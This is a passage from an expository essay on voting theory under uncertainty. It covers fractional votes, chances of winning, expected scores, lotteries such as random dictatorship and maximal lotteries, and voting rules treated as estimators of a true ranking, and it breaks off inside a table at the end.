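With three or more options, the group needs a way to turn pairwise totals into a ranking. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah (2016) measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of options that the rankings put in opposite orders. They then look for the group ranking with the smallest expected total distance from the rankings people actually hold.

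If the group ranks A above B, a person who prefers B with probability 0.45 adds 0.45 to the expected number of disagreements. Expected values add up, so the best group ranking depends only on the sum of people's pairwise probabilities, and correlations between people don't matter. This gives a reason to count probabilities as fractions of a vote, and makes the information much easier to collect. For each pair of options, an organiser only needs to ask "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?", and can put each question to a random sample of people. The sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population. Finding the exact best ranking is computationally hard when there are many options, but efficient methods can get close.

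Accounting for uncertainty can change the ranking. Procaccia and Shah consider the Mallows model, in which each person has a central ranking and other rankings become less likely the more they differ from it. When everyone is very uncertain, a person's net preference for one option over another is proportional to 2*g* + 1, where *g* is how many places apart the two are in the central ranking. The net preference is therefore 7/3 as large for options three places apart as for options one place apart. The best group ranking then moves towards the Borda ranking, because the Borda rule also gives more weight to a preference when the two options are further apart.

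Procaccia and Shah find that asking each person for a single ranking can, in the worst case, triple the group's expected disagreement. When they added simulated uncertainty to five collections of real rankings, the increase was at most about 1%. But much of the disagreement in these cases is unavoidable whatever the group chooses. When they counted only the avoidable part, the proportional increase was often large, and sometimes infinite because the best ranking had no avoidable disagreement.

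### The option most likely to win

A group could instead choose the option most likely to win a majority once everyone's doubts are resolved. This also avoids utilities, but it can give a different answer from adding fractions. In the example, Person 3 always votes for B, so A needs the votes of both Person 1 and Person 2.

| Votes for A | Probability if doubts are independent | Probability if Persons 1 and 2 always agree |
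|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2025 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3025 | 0.55 |
| Expected votes for A | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the doubts are independent, B wins with probability 0.2025 + 0.495 = 0.6975. If Persons 1 and 2 always share the same preference, A wins with probability 0.55. A's fractional count is 1.1 in both cases because it equals the expected number of votes for A, which, like the expected total utility, doesn't depend on whether the doubts are linked. The chance of a majority depends on how often the votes for A occur together.

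The link must be strong to change the likely winner here. Suppose that with probability *s* a single argument settles both people's doubts the same way, and that otherwise they decide independently. A then wins with probability 0.55*s* + 0.3025(1 − *s*), which exceeds one-half only if *s* is above about 0.8.

The two methods can disagree even if people's doubts are independent. If one person is sure to prefer A and two others each prefer it with probability 0.27, A gets 1.54 of the three votes. But B wins if both of the others prefer B, which has probability 0.73², or about 0.53. Such cases become rarer in large groups, where the number of votes for A is usually close to its expected value. In a large enough group whose members each prefer A with probability 0.55, A is nearly certain to win if their doubts are independent. If all their doubts depend on the same argument, A's chance stays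 at 0.55 at any group size.

Because Persons 1 and 2 rely on the same argument, the chance that a majority will end up preferring A rises from 0.30 to 0.55. This is relevant if the group wants a decision that most of its members will endorse later. It is less relevant if the group wants to take proper account of each person's present doubts. Sharing an argument doesn't make either person favour A more strongly, so a switch from B to A looks odd. An organiser may also have little idea how closely people's doubts are linked.

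### Calculating the chance of winning

We can list every case for three people, but 100 people with two possible rankings each give 2<sup>100</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Hazon, Aumann and colleagues (2012) avoid this in *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* by adding one voter at a time and keeping only the probability of each possible tally. After Person 1, A has one vote with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45. When we add Person 2, A can have exactly one vote in two ways, each with probability 0.2475. We can merge these into a single entry of 0.495 because we only need to know how many votes A has, not who cast them.

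For a fixed number of candidates, the number of possible tallies grows slowly enough for this to be practical. In an election with 100 voters and seven candidates under plurality rule, Hazon and colleagues' program took just over an hour and ended with about 22 million tallies. Their results also show that the most likely winner depends on the voting rule. In a small example with three voters and four candidates, one candidate has a 73% chance of winning under plurality, while another has a 70% chance under the Borda rule.

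If the number of candidates can grow with the number of voters, the exact calculation is #P-hard for plurality, Borda and Copeland, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of counting problems that nobody expects to solve efficiently. The proof for plurality uses an election in which one candidate is certain to get exactly one vote and wins all ties. That candidate wins only if no rival gets two votes, so the undecided voters must each choose a different rival. Calculating the chance of this amounts to counting the ways to pair each voter with a different candidate they might support, which is already known to be #P-hard.

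Sampling avoids most of the difficulty. We draw one ranking for each person from their distribution, find the winner, and repeat. The share of draws a candidate wins estimates their chance of winning. To be within ε of a true probability *p*, we need about *p*(1 − *p*)(*z*/ε)² draws, where *z* depends on the confidence we want. For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, about 16,600 draws are enough however many voters and candidates there are. If we know how people's doubts are linked, we can draw all their rankings together. Sampling works less well when two candidates have almost the same chance of winning, or when a candidate's chance is so small that they rarely win a draw.

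Similar problems arise when people's rankings are certain but their turnout isn't. A fractional count treats someone who votes with probability 0.7 as 0.7 of a vote. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2021) shows that under plurality a candidate's chance of winning is easy to calculate, even with many candidates, because each person can add a vote to only one candidate and so the candidates' totals are independent. Under the Borda rule the calculation is #P-hard, and it is hard even to tell whether a candidate has any chance of winning. However, an efficient method can estimate the chance of losing to within a chosen percentage of its true value, which is useful if the organiser wants to know how small the risk is that a favourite will fail.

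Some of the hard cases become easy when preferences have more structure. Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections*, study elections in which the options lie along a line, such as from left to right, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. They find efficient methods for when turnout is uncertain, covering several rules that are hard in general, including the search for a Condorcet winner. The methods assume that any two groups of voters of the same size are equally likely to turn out.

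### Ranking options by expected score

The chance of winning also doesn't reflect how well an option does when it loses. In *Most Expected Winner*, Ping and Stoyanovich (2023) propose choosing the option with the highest expected score instead. In their example, a single voter is equally likely to hold any of three rankings: B-A-C-D, C-A-B-D and D-A-B-C. A never comes first, so it has no chance of winning. But it always comes second, and its expected Borda score of 2 is the highest, ahead of B's 1.67. A may be a sensible compromise for someone who can't decide which extreme option is best.

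Ping and Stoyanovich also show that this option has the lowest expected regret, where regret is the gap between an option's score and the highest score in each possible case. The expected highest score is the same whatever the group chooses, so minimising expected regret means maximising expected score. Under the Borda rule, an option's expected score is the sum of its fractional votes against every other option, so the proposal is equivalent to counting fractional votes. A single person could use the same arithmetic to weigh rival moral theories by credence.

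Another of their examples is less convincing. Two voters use plurality. One votes for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the other votes for B or C with equal probability. B has the highest expected score, 0.8, while A has the highest chance of finishing first, 0.7, if ties count as finishing first. If ties are instead broken at random, B's chance of winning is 0.40 and A's is 0.35, so both methods choose B.

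Expected scores don't depend on how people's doubts are linked, so we can calculate them one person at a time. But if we know only part of someone's ranking and treat every way of completing it as equally likely, even the chance that a given option comes first can be hard to calculate. Ping and Stoyanovich find efficient methods for many common cases, including the Mallows model and ratings with ties. They applied one to 6,040 people's ratings of 200 films. *American Beauty* won under plurality and the first *Star Wars* film won under the Borda rule, so we still have to choose a scoring rule when we use expected scores.

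Committee elections show the same contrast between expected scores and chances of winning. Suppose voters mark every candidate they approve of, and the best committee of a given size is the one with the most approvals. *Social Welfare Maximization in Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* shows that when approvals are uncertain, the committee with the most expected approvals is easy to find. We add up each candidate's approval probabilities and take the candidates with the highest totals. This works even if the approvals depend on one another.

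Computing the probability that a committee is the best is harder. If all approvals are independent, this can be done efficiently for any given committee. If each voter instead has a probability distribution over whole ballots, the candidates' totals can depend on one another and the problem is NP-hard, so again nobody expects an efficient general method. Finding the committee most likely to be the best is also NP-hard for these ballots. The paper leaves open how hard this search is when approvals are independent, even if every uncertain approval has probability one-half.

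### Cycles survive averaging

Fractional votes don't remove Condorcet cycles. If everyone in a group is evenly torn between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group has the same cycle as each member, however large the group is.

When the majorities differ in size, the group can override the weakest. Suppose the average probabilities are 0.70 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C, and 0.55 for C over A. The ranking A-B-C conflicts only with the majority for C over A. Its expected disagreement is 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.55 = 1.2 pairs per person, the lowest of any ranking, so Procaccia and Shah's method chooses it. The Borda rule also puts A first. But A still loses to C in a direct comparison, so the group has to switch from A to C if B drops out. Arrow's theorem applies to fractional votes too, because ordinary ballots are a special case of them. Some theorists use a lottery to choose among the options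 in a cycle.

### The missing strength of preference

The more serious objection is that a probability doesn't measure how much someone cares. A person can be 99% sure of a trivial preference and only 55% sure of one that would change their life. In the kindergarten example, the dying child can cast at most one vote against four.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, probabilities partly reflect the strength of a preference, because larger utility gaps make choices more consistent. But the effect levels off as the probability approaches 1. If β is 1, a utility gap of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, so doubling the gap adds less than 0.01 of a vote.

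Defenders can reply that information about how strongly people prefer one option to another is often unavailable in a form that can be compared between people. For example, the New York City Mayor's office collected views on making the city greener through All Our Ideas, a website that asks people to choose between pairs of ideas. Asking how likely they are to prefer one idea to the other would be a small change. Asking how much each idea is worth to them, on a scale that means the same to every resident, would be much harder. Procaccia and Shah suggest extending their model to uncertain utilities, but say it is unclear whether a limited set of questions could then lead to nearly optimal choices.

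This is a good reason to use fractional votes when we know little about how strong people's preferences are, or when whoever sets the common scale would in effect decide the result, but it doesn't justify ignoring what we do know. If the gains in the example are even roughly right, B wins only because the count leaves them out. The reply also concerns comparisons between different people, but Person 1 might be able to say, without comparing themselves to anyone else, that A would matter ten times as much to them if they prefer A as B would if they prefer B. The fractional count discards that information too.

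## Choosing by lottery

Under the fractional count, B wins the example by 1.9 votes to 1.1, so the group chooses B for certain. Some theorists think the group should instead choose at random, with probabilities that reflect what its members want. In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, Pattanaik and Barrett consider a society in which every member would choose x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3. They see no obvious reason why the society's choice should be definite.

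### Averaging the probabilities

In 1973 the economist Michael Intriligator proposed that each person give their probability of choosing each option, and that the group average these probabilities and use the averages to draw an option at random. In the example, A's average probability is (0.55 + 0.55 + 0)/3, so the group draws A with a probability of about 0.37 and B with a probability of about 0.63.

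Intriligator derived the average from three axioms:

- Whatever distributions people report, the procedure returns a distribution.
- If everyone gives an option probability zero, so does the group.
- If one person raises their probability for an option and the others keep theirs the same, the group's probability for it rises, and at the same rate whoever the person is.

Suppose this rate is a constant *c* for option A. The group's probability for A is then *c* times the sum of everyone's probabilities for A, plus a fixed number, which is zero by the second axiom. If all *n* people are certain of A, they give every other option probability zero. The group must do the same, which leaves A with probability 1. The sum is then *n*, so *c* must be 1/*n*, and the rule is to average everyone's probabilities.

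The result depends mostly on the third axiom, since a constant and equal rate is close to the definition of an average. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Settling the Score*, call the axiom "rather esoteric" and note that in 1977 Rice found an error in Intriligator's characterisation and proposed a fix. They prove, without using the axiom, that with three or more options the average is the only rule that treats all people alike and meets two other conditions. The first is that if everyone gives an option the same probability, the group must give it that probability too. The second is that the group's probability for an option must depend only on the probabilities people give to that option.

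A case with two people shows why. Suppose one gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The group must give C 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A and B together. We can repeat this with A and C, or B and C, in the place of A and B. Each pair must share 0.4, which is possible only if each option gets 0.2. So an option that gets 0.4 from one person and nothing from the other always ends up with 0.2. Now change the reports:

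| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The other | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Group | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

C gets 0.4 because both people agree on it, and B gets 0.2 by the previous step. A must get the remaining 0.4, which is the average of 0.6 and 0.2. The general proof in *Settling the Score* also starts with options that only one person supports.

With only two options, other rules meet the same conditions. One is to take the median of people's probabilities, which in the example would give A a probability of 0.55. The case for 0.37 therefore depends on wanting the group to use the same rule for two options as for three.

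Nitzan's *Social Preference Ordering in a Probabilistic Voting Model* (1975) defends the average rule on the grounds that it meets four of Arrow's conditions and takes account of minorities and of how strongly people feel. It reflects strength of feeling only if people who feel more strongly also choose more consistently. Nitzan also points out that the rule ranks the options completely and without cycles, which follows from giving each option a single number. But the ranking of the remaining options can change when one drops out. If everyone is evenly torn between A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, all three options tie at one-third. Without B, C's chance rises to two-thirds and A's stays at one-third.

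### Is a probability a request for a draw?

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give a more recent argument for averaging, based on unanimity. They adapt the Pareto principle to choice probabilities by requiring that any linear inequality satisfied by everyone's probabilities also hold for the group's. For example, if everyone is at least twice as likely to choose x as y from some menu, the group must be too. The group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the individual ones, because otherwise some linear inequality would hold for every person but fail for the group. This argument allows different weights for each menu, but they prove that a single set of weights works for every menu.

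In the example, nobody gives A a probability above 0.55, so their principle forbids the group to choose A for certain. It allows the group to choose B for certain only if Person 3 has all the weight.

One argument for averaging is that it is safer than adding up utilities when we don't know how strongly people feel. Suppose 90% of one population and 30% of another, equally large, prefer a to b. With equal weights, the average rule chooses a with probability 0.6. If everyone gains the same amount from getting their way, adding up utilities always chooses a. If people in the second population gain three times as much as people in the first, it always chooses b. We can't tell from data on choices which case we are in, and the average rule gives the same probability in both. This is an advantage if we know nothing about the gains, but if we know something about them, we would want the answer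 to change.

The adapted Pareto principle also treats a person's probability as an opinion about how often the group should choose something, and most people who are unsure have no such opinion. Suppose someone is 70% confident that x is better than y, with equal amounts at stake either way. If the group chooses x, this person gets the better option with probability 0.7. If the group instead draws x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3, that probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so a person who wants the better option should ask for x rather than the lottery.

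A draw does no better if the 0.7 comes from something else. If the person's tastes vary from day to day, a draw matches their taste on the day only 58% of the time, while always choosing x matches it 70% of the time. Asking them on the day would match it every time. If the person has a settled preference that a survey measured badly, a draw only adds randomness to the survey's errors. So, in answer to Pattanaik and Barrett, a society whose members all choose x with probability 0.7 usually does have a reason to choose x. The case for a lottery is stronger when people disagree.

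### Random dictatorship

If each person names one option with certainty, the average rule amounts to picking a person at random and adopting their favourite, which theorists call random dictatorship. People have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and that voter then gets the option they named.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a non-random rule never rewards lying and has at least three possible winners, it must have a dictator. Gibbard extended the analysis to random rules in 1977. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) explains that this work has an implication for choices among three or more options. Random dictatorship, in which each voter is equally likely to be chosen as the dictator, is the only rule that treats voters alike, always elects a unanimous favourite, and never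 rewards lying, whatever utilities lie behind people's rankings.

The protection doesn't extend to people who report doubts. Under the average rule, A's chance rises steadily with the probability that Person 1 reports for A, so Person 1, who expects to gain more from A than from B, does best by reporting 1. If Persons 1 and 2 both exaggerate, A's chance rises from 0.37 to 0.67. People who want the group's probabilities to be close to their own also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, one person's ideal probability for the first option is 0.8 and everyone else's is 0.2. With two people, honest reports average 0.5, but the first person can raise the average to 0.6 by reporting 1. The average rule is therefore a poor way to learn how unsure people are, though random dictatorship works well for learning their favourites.

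### How the axioms distribute power

Arrow's conditions allow only procedures with a dictator. Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, study what happens if people still have definite rankings but the group may choose at random. They require three things:

- The probabilities for a menu depend only on how people rank the options on it.
- The group never chooses an option if everyone prefers another one on the menu.
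- Adding options to a menu never raises the chance of an option that was already there. (This is called regularity.)

They find that power under any such rule is almost exactly what it would be under a random dictatorship, where each person has a fixed chance of deciding. These chances, or weights, may be unequal. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social Choice* gives a related result for rules that can return ties, in which a coalition's power is the sum of its members' weights. With equal weights, 51 people out of 100 have 51% of the power, whereas under majority rule they would have all of it.

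Pattanaik and Barrett reach a harsher result for people whose choices are themselves random. They assume that both individual and group choices satisfy regularity and Luce's choice axiom. In the Plackett-Luce model, the axiom means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If the procedure also meets probabilistic versions of Arrow's independence and unanimity conditions, one person's probabilities become the group's, whatever the others report.

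Averaging doesn't get around this result, because the average of two people's choice probabilities usually violates Luce's axiom even when each person satisfies it. Suppose one person prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and therefore A to C with probability 0.99. Another person is evenly split on every pair. The averages are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C, and 0.74 for A over C, but Luce's axiom would require the last to be 0.84. The group can avoid a dictator if we stop requiring it to satisfy Luce's axiom, and we have little reason to expect that of a group whose members disagree.

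### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship uses only people's favourites. Another kind of lottery uses the majority margin between each pair of options, which is the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. When people are uncertain about their values, we can take the probability that each person prefers the first option minus the probability that they prefer the second, and use the average across people as the margin.

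We can find this lottery by imagining a game. Two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option the majority prefers wins the margin from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should always name it. In a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so the players have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a player can choose probabilities so that they never lose on average, whatever the opponent names. A maximal lottery is a set of such probabilities, which the group uses to choose an option.

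Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.3. A player who names A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* wins, on average:

- 0.3*c* − 0.1*b* against an opponent who names A
- 0.1*a* − 0.2*c* against an opponent who names B
- 0.2*b* − 0.3*a* against an opponent who names C

None of these can be negative. Setting all three to zero gives *b* = 3*c* and *a* = 2*c*. The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6.

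Each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the *other* two, so an option can become less likely to be chosen when people rank it higher. Suppose 15% of the group move C from just below A to just above it, and nothing else changes. C now beats A by 0.6 instead of 0.3, but C's chance falls from 1/6 to 1/9, while B's rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This makes sense in the game, because naming A has become riskier, so there is less need for C, which loses to B. But it is hard to defend as a response to people coming to like C more.

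Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, defend maximal lotteries with two consistency conditions. The first is that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they merge. The second applies to variants, which are options that everyone ranks next to each other. Adding a variant of one option shouldn't change the chances of options that aren't its variants, and the variants should share their combined chance in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options.

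Borda's rule and random dictatorship both meet the condition about merging groups but not the one about variants. Random dictatorship does preserve the other options' chances when someone adds a variant, but it fails the second condition because it divides the variants' combined chance using only the views of people who rank one of them first. Brandl and colleagues prove that no non-random rule in their framework meets both conditions, and that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that does. The framework also requires the rule to be continuous and to rarely leave more than one lottery to choose from.

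Maximal lotteries use chance much less than random dictatorship does. A Condorcet winner wins for certain, so the group in the example chooses B, and the 21 voters with four candidates choose C. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a common spatial model, one exists 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. When no Condorcet winner exists, the draw is still usually between only a few options.

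### Choosing between two options in proportion to support

In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) uses chance for more than breaking ties and cycles. Sprumont thinks it can make sense to choose A with probability 0.55 when 55% of people prefer A to B, so that the minority isn't always overruled. A maximal lottery would choose A for certain.

Sprumont assumes that we know only what share of people prefer one option to the other in each pair, and looks for rules that extend these shares to larger menus. Ideally, the group would choose as if it drew a ranking at random and took the highest-ranked available option. This is always possible if the shares come from people with coherent rankings, because we can draw from any distribution of rankings that produces the shares.

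However, there is usually more than one such distribution, because groups with the same pairwise shares can have different favourites. We therefore can't work out from the shares alone how likely each option should be on a larger menu.

Simple formulas, such as making each option's chance proportional to its Borda score, don't solve the problem. If everyone ranks three options A-B-C, the Borda formula gives B a one-third chance of winning even though every person prefers A. Sprumont proves that no rule whose probabilities are a linear function of the shares can always choose as a unanimous group would. A rule also can't use only the comparisons between options on the menu and guarantee that adding an option never raises another's chance. These conflicts disappear if people's rankings come from certain restricted families, in which the pairwise shares determine every other probability.

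### Bad draws and fair chances

A lottery can select an option that most people strongly oppose. Among the 21 voters, random dictatorship gives A the highest chance of any candidate, 8/21 or about 38%, even though 13 voters rank A last. Lederer cites a result by Benoît that implies every random rule that never rewards lying, whatever people's utilities, sometimes gives a chance to an option that all but one voter rank last.

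Lederer considers a compromise in which an option wins for certain if all but *k* voters name it, and otherwise the group uses random dictatorship. Voters still have no reason to lie if their preference for their first choice over their second is at least *k* times as strong as their preference for their second over their last. But if voters might be almost indifferent between their top two options, no rule can do much better than random dictatorship while giving voters no reason to lie and never picking an option that everyone likes less than another.

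A proportional draw also satisfies fewer people on average than majority rule. Brandt considers three people, two of whom prefer a to b. Majority rule satisfies two-thirds of them. A proportional draw satisfies each member of the majority with probability 2/3 and the other person with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/9. The draw does even worse if people dislike risk. In the A/B example, where we know the gains, drawing A with probability 0.37 captures on average only 37% of A's 8.1-unit lead.

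The main reply is that averages don't show who gets their way. Majority rule never satisfies the third person, however many times the same three people vote, while a draw gives that person a one-third chance each time. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey connect this with Diamond's point that tossing a coin for a benefit can be fairer than giving it to someone outright. They also argue that a cycle should be settled by a draw, because any definite choice would favour some people over others with an equally good claim. When two people disagree about two options, the vote is tied, so even defenders of majority rule need a coin toss to settle it.

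This reply is most convincing when a decision recurs. Brandl and colleagues give the example of coworkers who choose a lunch place every day. If two of them prefer one place and the third prefers another, a proportional draw will probably give the third person their choice between 84 and 116 times over 300 lunches. Majority rule would never give it to them. Taking turns would give it to them exactly 100 times, but someone has to keep track of the turns, and whoever goes last may get fewer turns if the arrangement ends early. Each day's draw is equally fair before it is held. In a single important decision, such as a presidential election, no later draws can make up for a bad one, and Brandl and colleagues expect that many people would see a lottery as a failure of democracy.

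The group can sometimes avoid the draw by dividing a resource among the options. If the options are uses for a budget, the average rule can give each one a share of the money instead of a chance of getting all of it. Elkind and colleagues find that the average rule treats people more fairly in this setting than the other rules they study. For example, if a third of the people want at least 60% of the budget to go to parks, parks get at least 20%. Dividing helps only if a share of an option is worth having. Draining 37% of a wetland might ruin it as a habitat without creating enough dry land to build on.

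None of these replies shows why Person 1's own doubts would give them a reason to want a lottery. Person 3 loses something if the group always chooses A, and can reasonably ask for a turn. But Person 1's doubts do not add another person who loses out when the group always follows Person 1's slight preference for A. Some philosophers propose choosing a moral theory at random, with each theory's chance proportional to one's credence in it. To defend this on grounds of fairness, they would have to explain why theories, as well as people, are owed a fair chance.

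## Treating stated values as noisy measurements

Fractional votes and lotteries both treat Person 1's 0.55 as accurate. But if Person 1 has a settled preference that a survey measured badly, the group has to estimate that preference, much as a doctor takes several readings to estimate a patient's usual blood pressure.

### One truth or many

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, people's preferences are their own, and voting aims to find a good compromise. In the second, some options really are better than others, and each vote is someone's imperfect observation of which ones. Pivato's theorem about large populations combines parts of both by assuming that each person has their own true utility and reports it with some error.

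If there is one truth for everyone, one person's answer is evidence about whether another person is right. Suppose Person 3 were 90% confident of B instead of certain, and all three people had started from even odds and considered independent evidence. Multiplying their odds for A would then give (0.55/0.45)² × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.17, which is a 14% probability that A is better. But if each person has their own truth, Person 3's confidence is not evidence about what is better for Persons 1 and 2.

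Perfect measurement would therefore end the disagreement in the first case. In the second, the group would have a definite ranking from each person but would still have to decide how to combine the rankings.

### The most likely ranking

For a choice between two options, Condorcet assumed that one is truly better, that each voter identifies it with the same probability *p* above one-half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If A gets *k* more votes than B, the votes are (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely if A is better as they are if B is. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains, this gives a justification for majority rule. The majority's choice is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the answer that makes the observed votes most probable. The strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a vote of 501 to 499 is exactly as strong as a vote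 of 2 to 0.

With more options, Condorcet's voter compares every pair, gets each comparison right with probability *p*, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. This is the Mallows model, which Procaccia and Shah used to describe a person's uncertainty about their own ranking. Suppose a ballot disagrees with the true ranking on *d* of the *M* pairs. The voter has made *d* mistakes and *M* − *d* correct comparisons, so the probability of the ballot is proportional to

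*p*<sup>*M* − *d*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>, and therefore to φ<sup>*d*</sup>, where φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Because voters' mistakes are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of their ballots. The result is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements. Since φ is less than 1, the most likely true ranking is the one with the fewest total disagreements. Choosing this ranking is called the Kemeny rule, and Peyton Young showed in 1988 that it solves Condorcet's problem. Procaccia and Shah minimised the same quantity to find a compromise between people with no shared truth, so we can defend the rule whether voting is meant to find the truth or to reach a compromise.

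For the 21 voters with four candidates, the Kemeny ranking is C-B-D-A, which has 41 disagreements with the ballots. B-C-D-A has 42. If *p* is 0.6, C-B-D-A is only 1.5 times as likely as B-C-D-A.

The most likely ranking may not begin with the option that is most likely to be best. To find the probability that B is best, we add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put B first. If every ranking is equally likely before the vote and *p* is 0.6, C is best with probability 0.59 and B with probability 0.41. If *p* is 0.52, B is best with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.37, although C-B-D-A is still the most likely ranking. The same ballots can therefore support either the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner, depending on how often we think voters make mistakes.

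### Which voting rules can be estimators?

Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether each voting rule people already use is the maximum-likelihood estimator for some kind of noise. They assume that votes are independent given the truth and that every voter is equally prone to error. Without independence the question is trivial, because we can justify any rule by inventing a noise model that gives probability zero to every set of votes on which the rule would be wrong.

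Their test divides the votes into two sets. If a rule gives the same result for each set but a different result for all the votes together, it can't be a maximum-likelihood estimate. A result that makes each set of votes as probable as possible also makes all the votes together as probable as possible, because their joint probability is the product of the two sets' probabilities.

The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, fails this test as a way to find the best option. Suppose 13 people vote as follows:

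| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | B, A, C |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B |

In the first group of 13 voters, C drops out first and its three votes go to A, which beats B 7 to 6. In a second group of 13, B and C swap places on every ballot, so A wins again. But when the groups vote together, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A drops out first.

Copeland also fails the test, both for finding the best option and for finding the full ranking. The single transferable vote passes for full rankings. The Borda rule, plurality and every other rule that gives points for each position on a ballot pass for both. To justify one of these points-based rules for finding the best option, Conitzer and Sandholm make the probability of a ballot proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the truly best option. Under the Borda rule with three options, a voter would then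 put the best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7.

This makes the rule's assumptions explicit, so we can ask whether they are realistic. Under the model corresponding to plurality, a voter who doesn't rank the best option first is just as likely to rank it last as second. That seems implausible for voters who know anything about the options.

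### Finding the truth when the noise is unknown

In practice we rarely know the noise model. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) consider it too demanding to require a maximum-likelihood rule, and instead ask how many votes a rule needs to find the true ranking. They study rules, including Kemeny and Copeland, that return the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever those majorities are consistent with one. Under the Mallows model, the number of votes these rules need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule can achieve a slower growth rate. If *p* is 0.6, a standard bound on sampling error implies that about 340 votes are enough to find the true ranking of ten options with 95% probability, and about 575 for 100 options.

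Plurality can need exponentially many votes. With 100 options and the same *p*, it needs more than 10<sup>16</sup>, because it counts only first choices, and voters almost never put either of the two worst options first, which makes it hard to determine which is worse. This matters much less if the group only wants to know which option is best. The Borda rule uses every position on the ballot, and the number of votes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

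Caragiannis and colleagues then relax the noise model, assuming only that a ballot becomes less likely the more pairs it orders wrongly. Given enough independent votes, all the majority-based rules above still find the true ranking, and so do plurality, Borda and the other rules that give points for positions. Copeland therefore reliably finds the true ranking in a large enough electorate, even though it isn't a maximum-likelihood estimator for any model of independent noise.

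Despite the guarantee, the rules can disagree in small electorates. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with 11 voters in which majority preferences give the ranking A-B-C, but B has more first places than A and appears more often in the top two. Any rule that gives points for positions will rank B above A unless it gives every position the same number of points.

They then ask which ways of measuring a ballot's distance from the truth preserve the guarantee. For the majority-based rules, the condition is that, for any pair of options, at least half of the possible ballots within any given distance of the true ranking put the pair in the correct order. If this fails, they can construct a noise model in which nearer ballots are always more likely, yet there is a pair that most voters order incorrectly, so collecting more votes only reinforces the mistake.

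An even more robust method is to choose the complete ranking that appears on the most ballots. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah show that this rule finds the truth under any "reasonable" noise, and that it is the only one in a large family of rules to do so. But it may need very many ballots. With ten options and *p* = 0.6 in the Mallows model, the true ranking appears on about one ballot in 4,200, while each of the nine rankings that differ from it by one swap of neighbouring options appears on about one in 6,400.

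Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, choose a voting rule without assuming there is a correct answer, because they think that assumption may be wrong where people legitimately disagree. They randomly split the voters into two groups, apply each candidate rule to both, and choose the rule whose two results agree most closely. In their experiments, when the votes did come from a known noise model, this method chose the maximum-likelihood rule where it could.

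Comparing the results from two random halves of a group shows how much the result depends on who was in each half. This dependence can be large. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2014 and 2021, two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of those accepted. But agreement between the halves doesn't show that the result is correct, since they will also agree if everyone makes the same mistake.

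### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and we measure each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.54 on average. When we choose the option that looks best, we tend to choose one whose value we overestimated. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. It affects any group that adds up reported utilities and then expects the winning option to be worth as much as its total.

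The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what we would have expected before measuring it. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a measurement *x* has normal errors with variance *s*². The expected true value is then

*x* / (1 + *s*²).

The noisier the measurement, the more the estimate shrinks towards 0. This can reverse a choice:

| Option | Measured value | Noise variance | Expected true value |
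|---|---|---|---|
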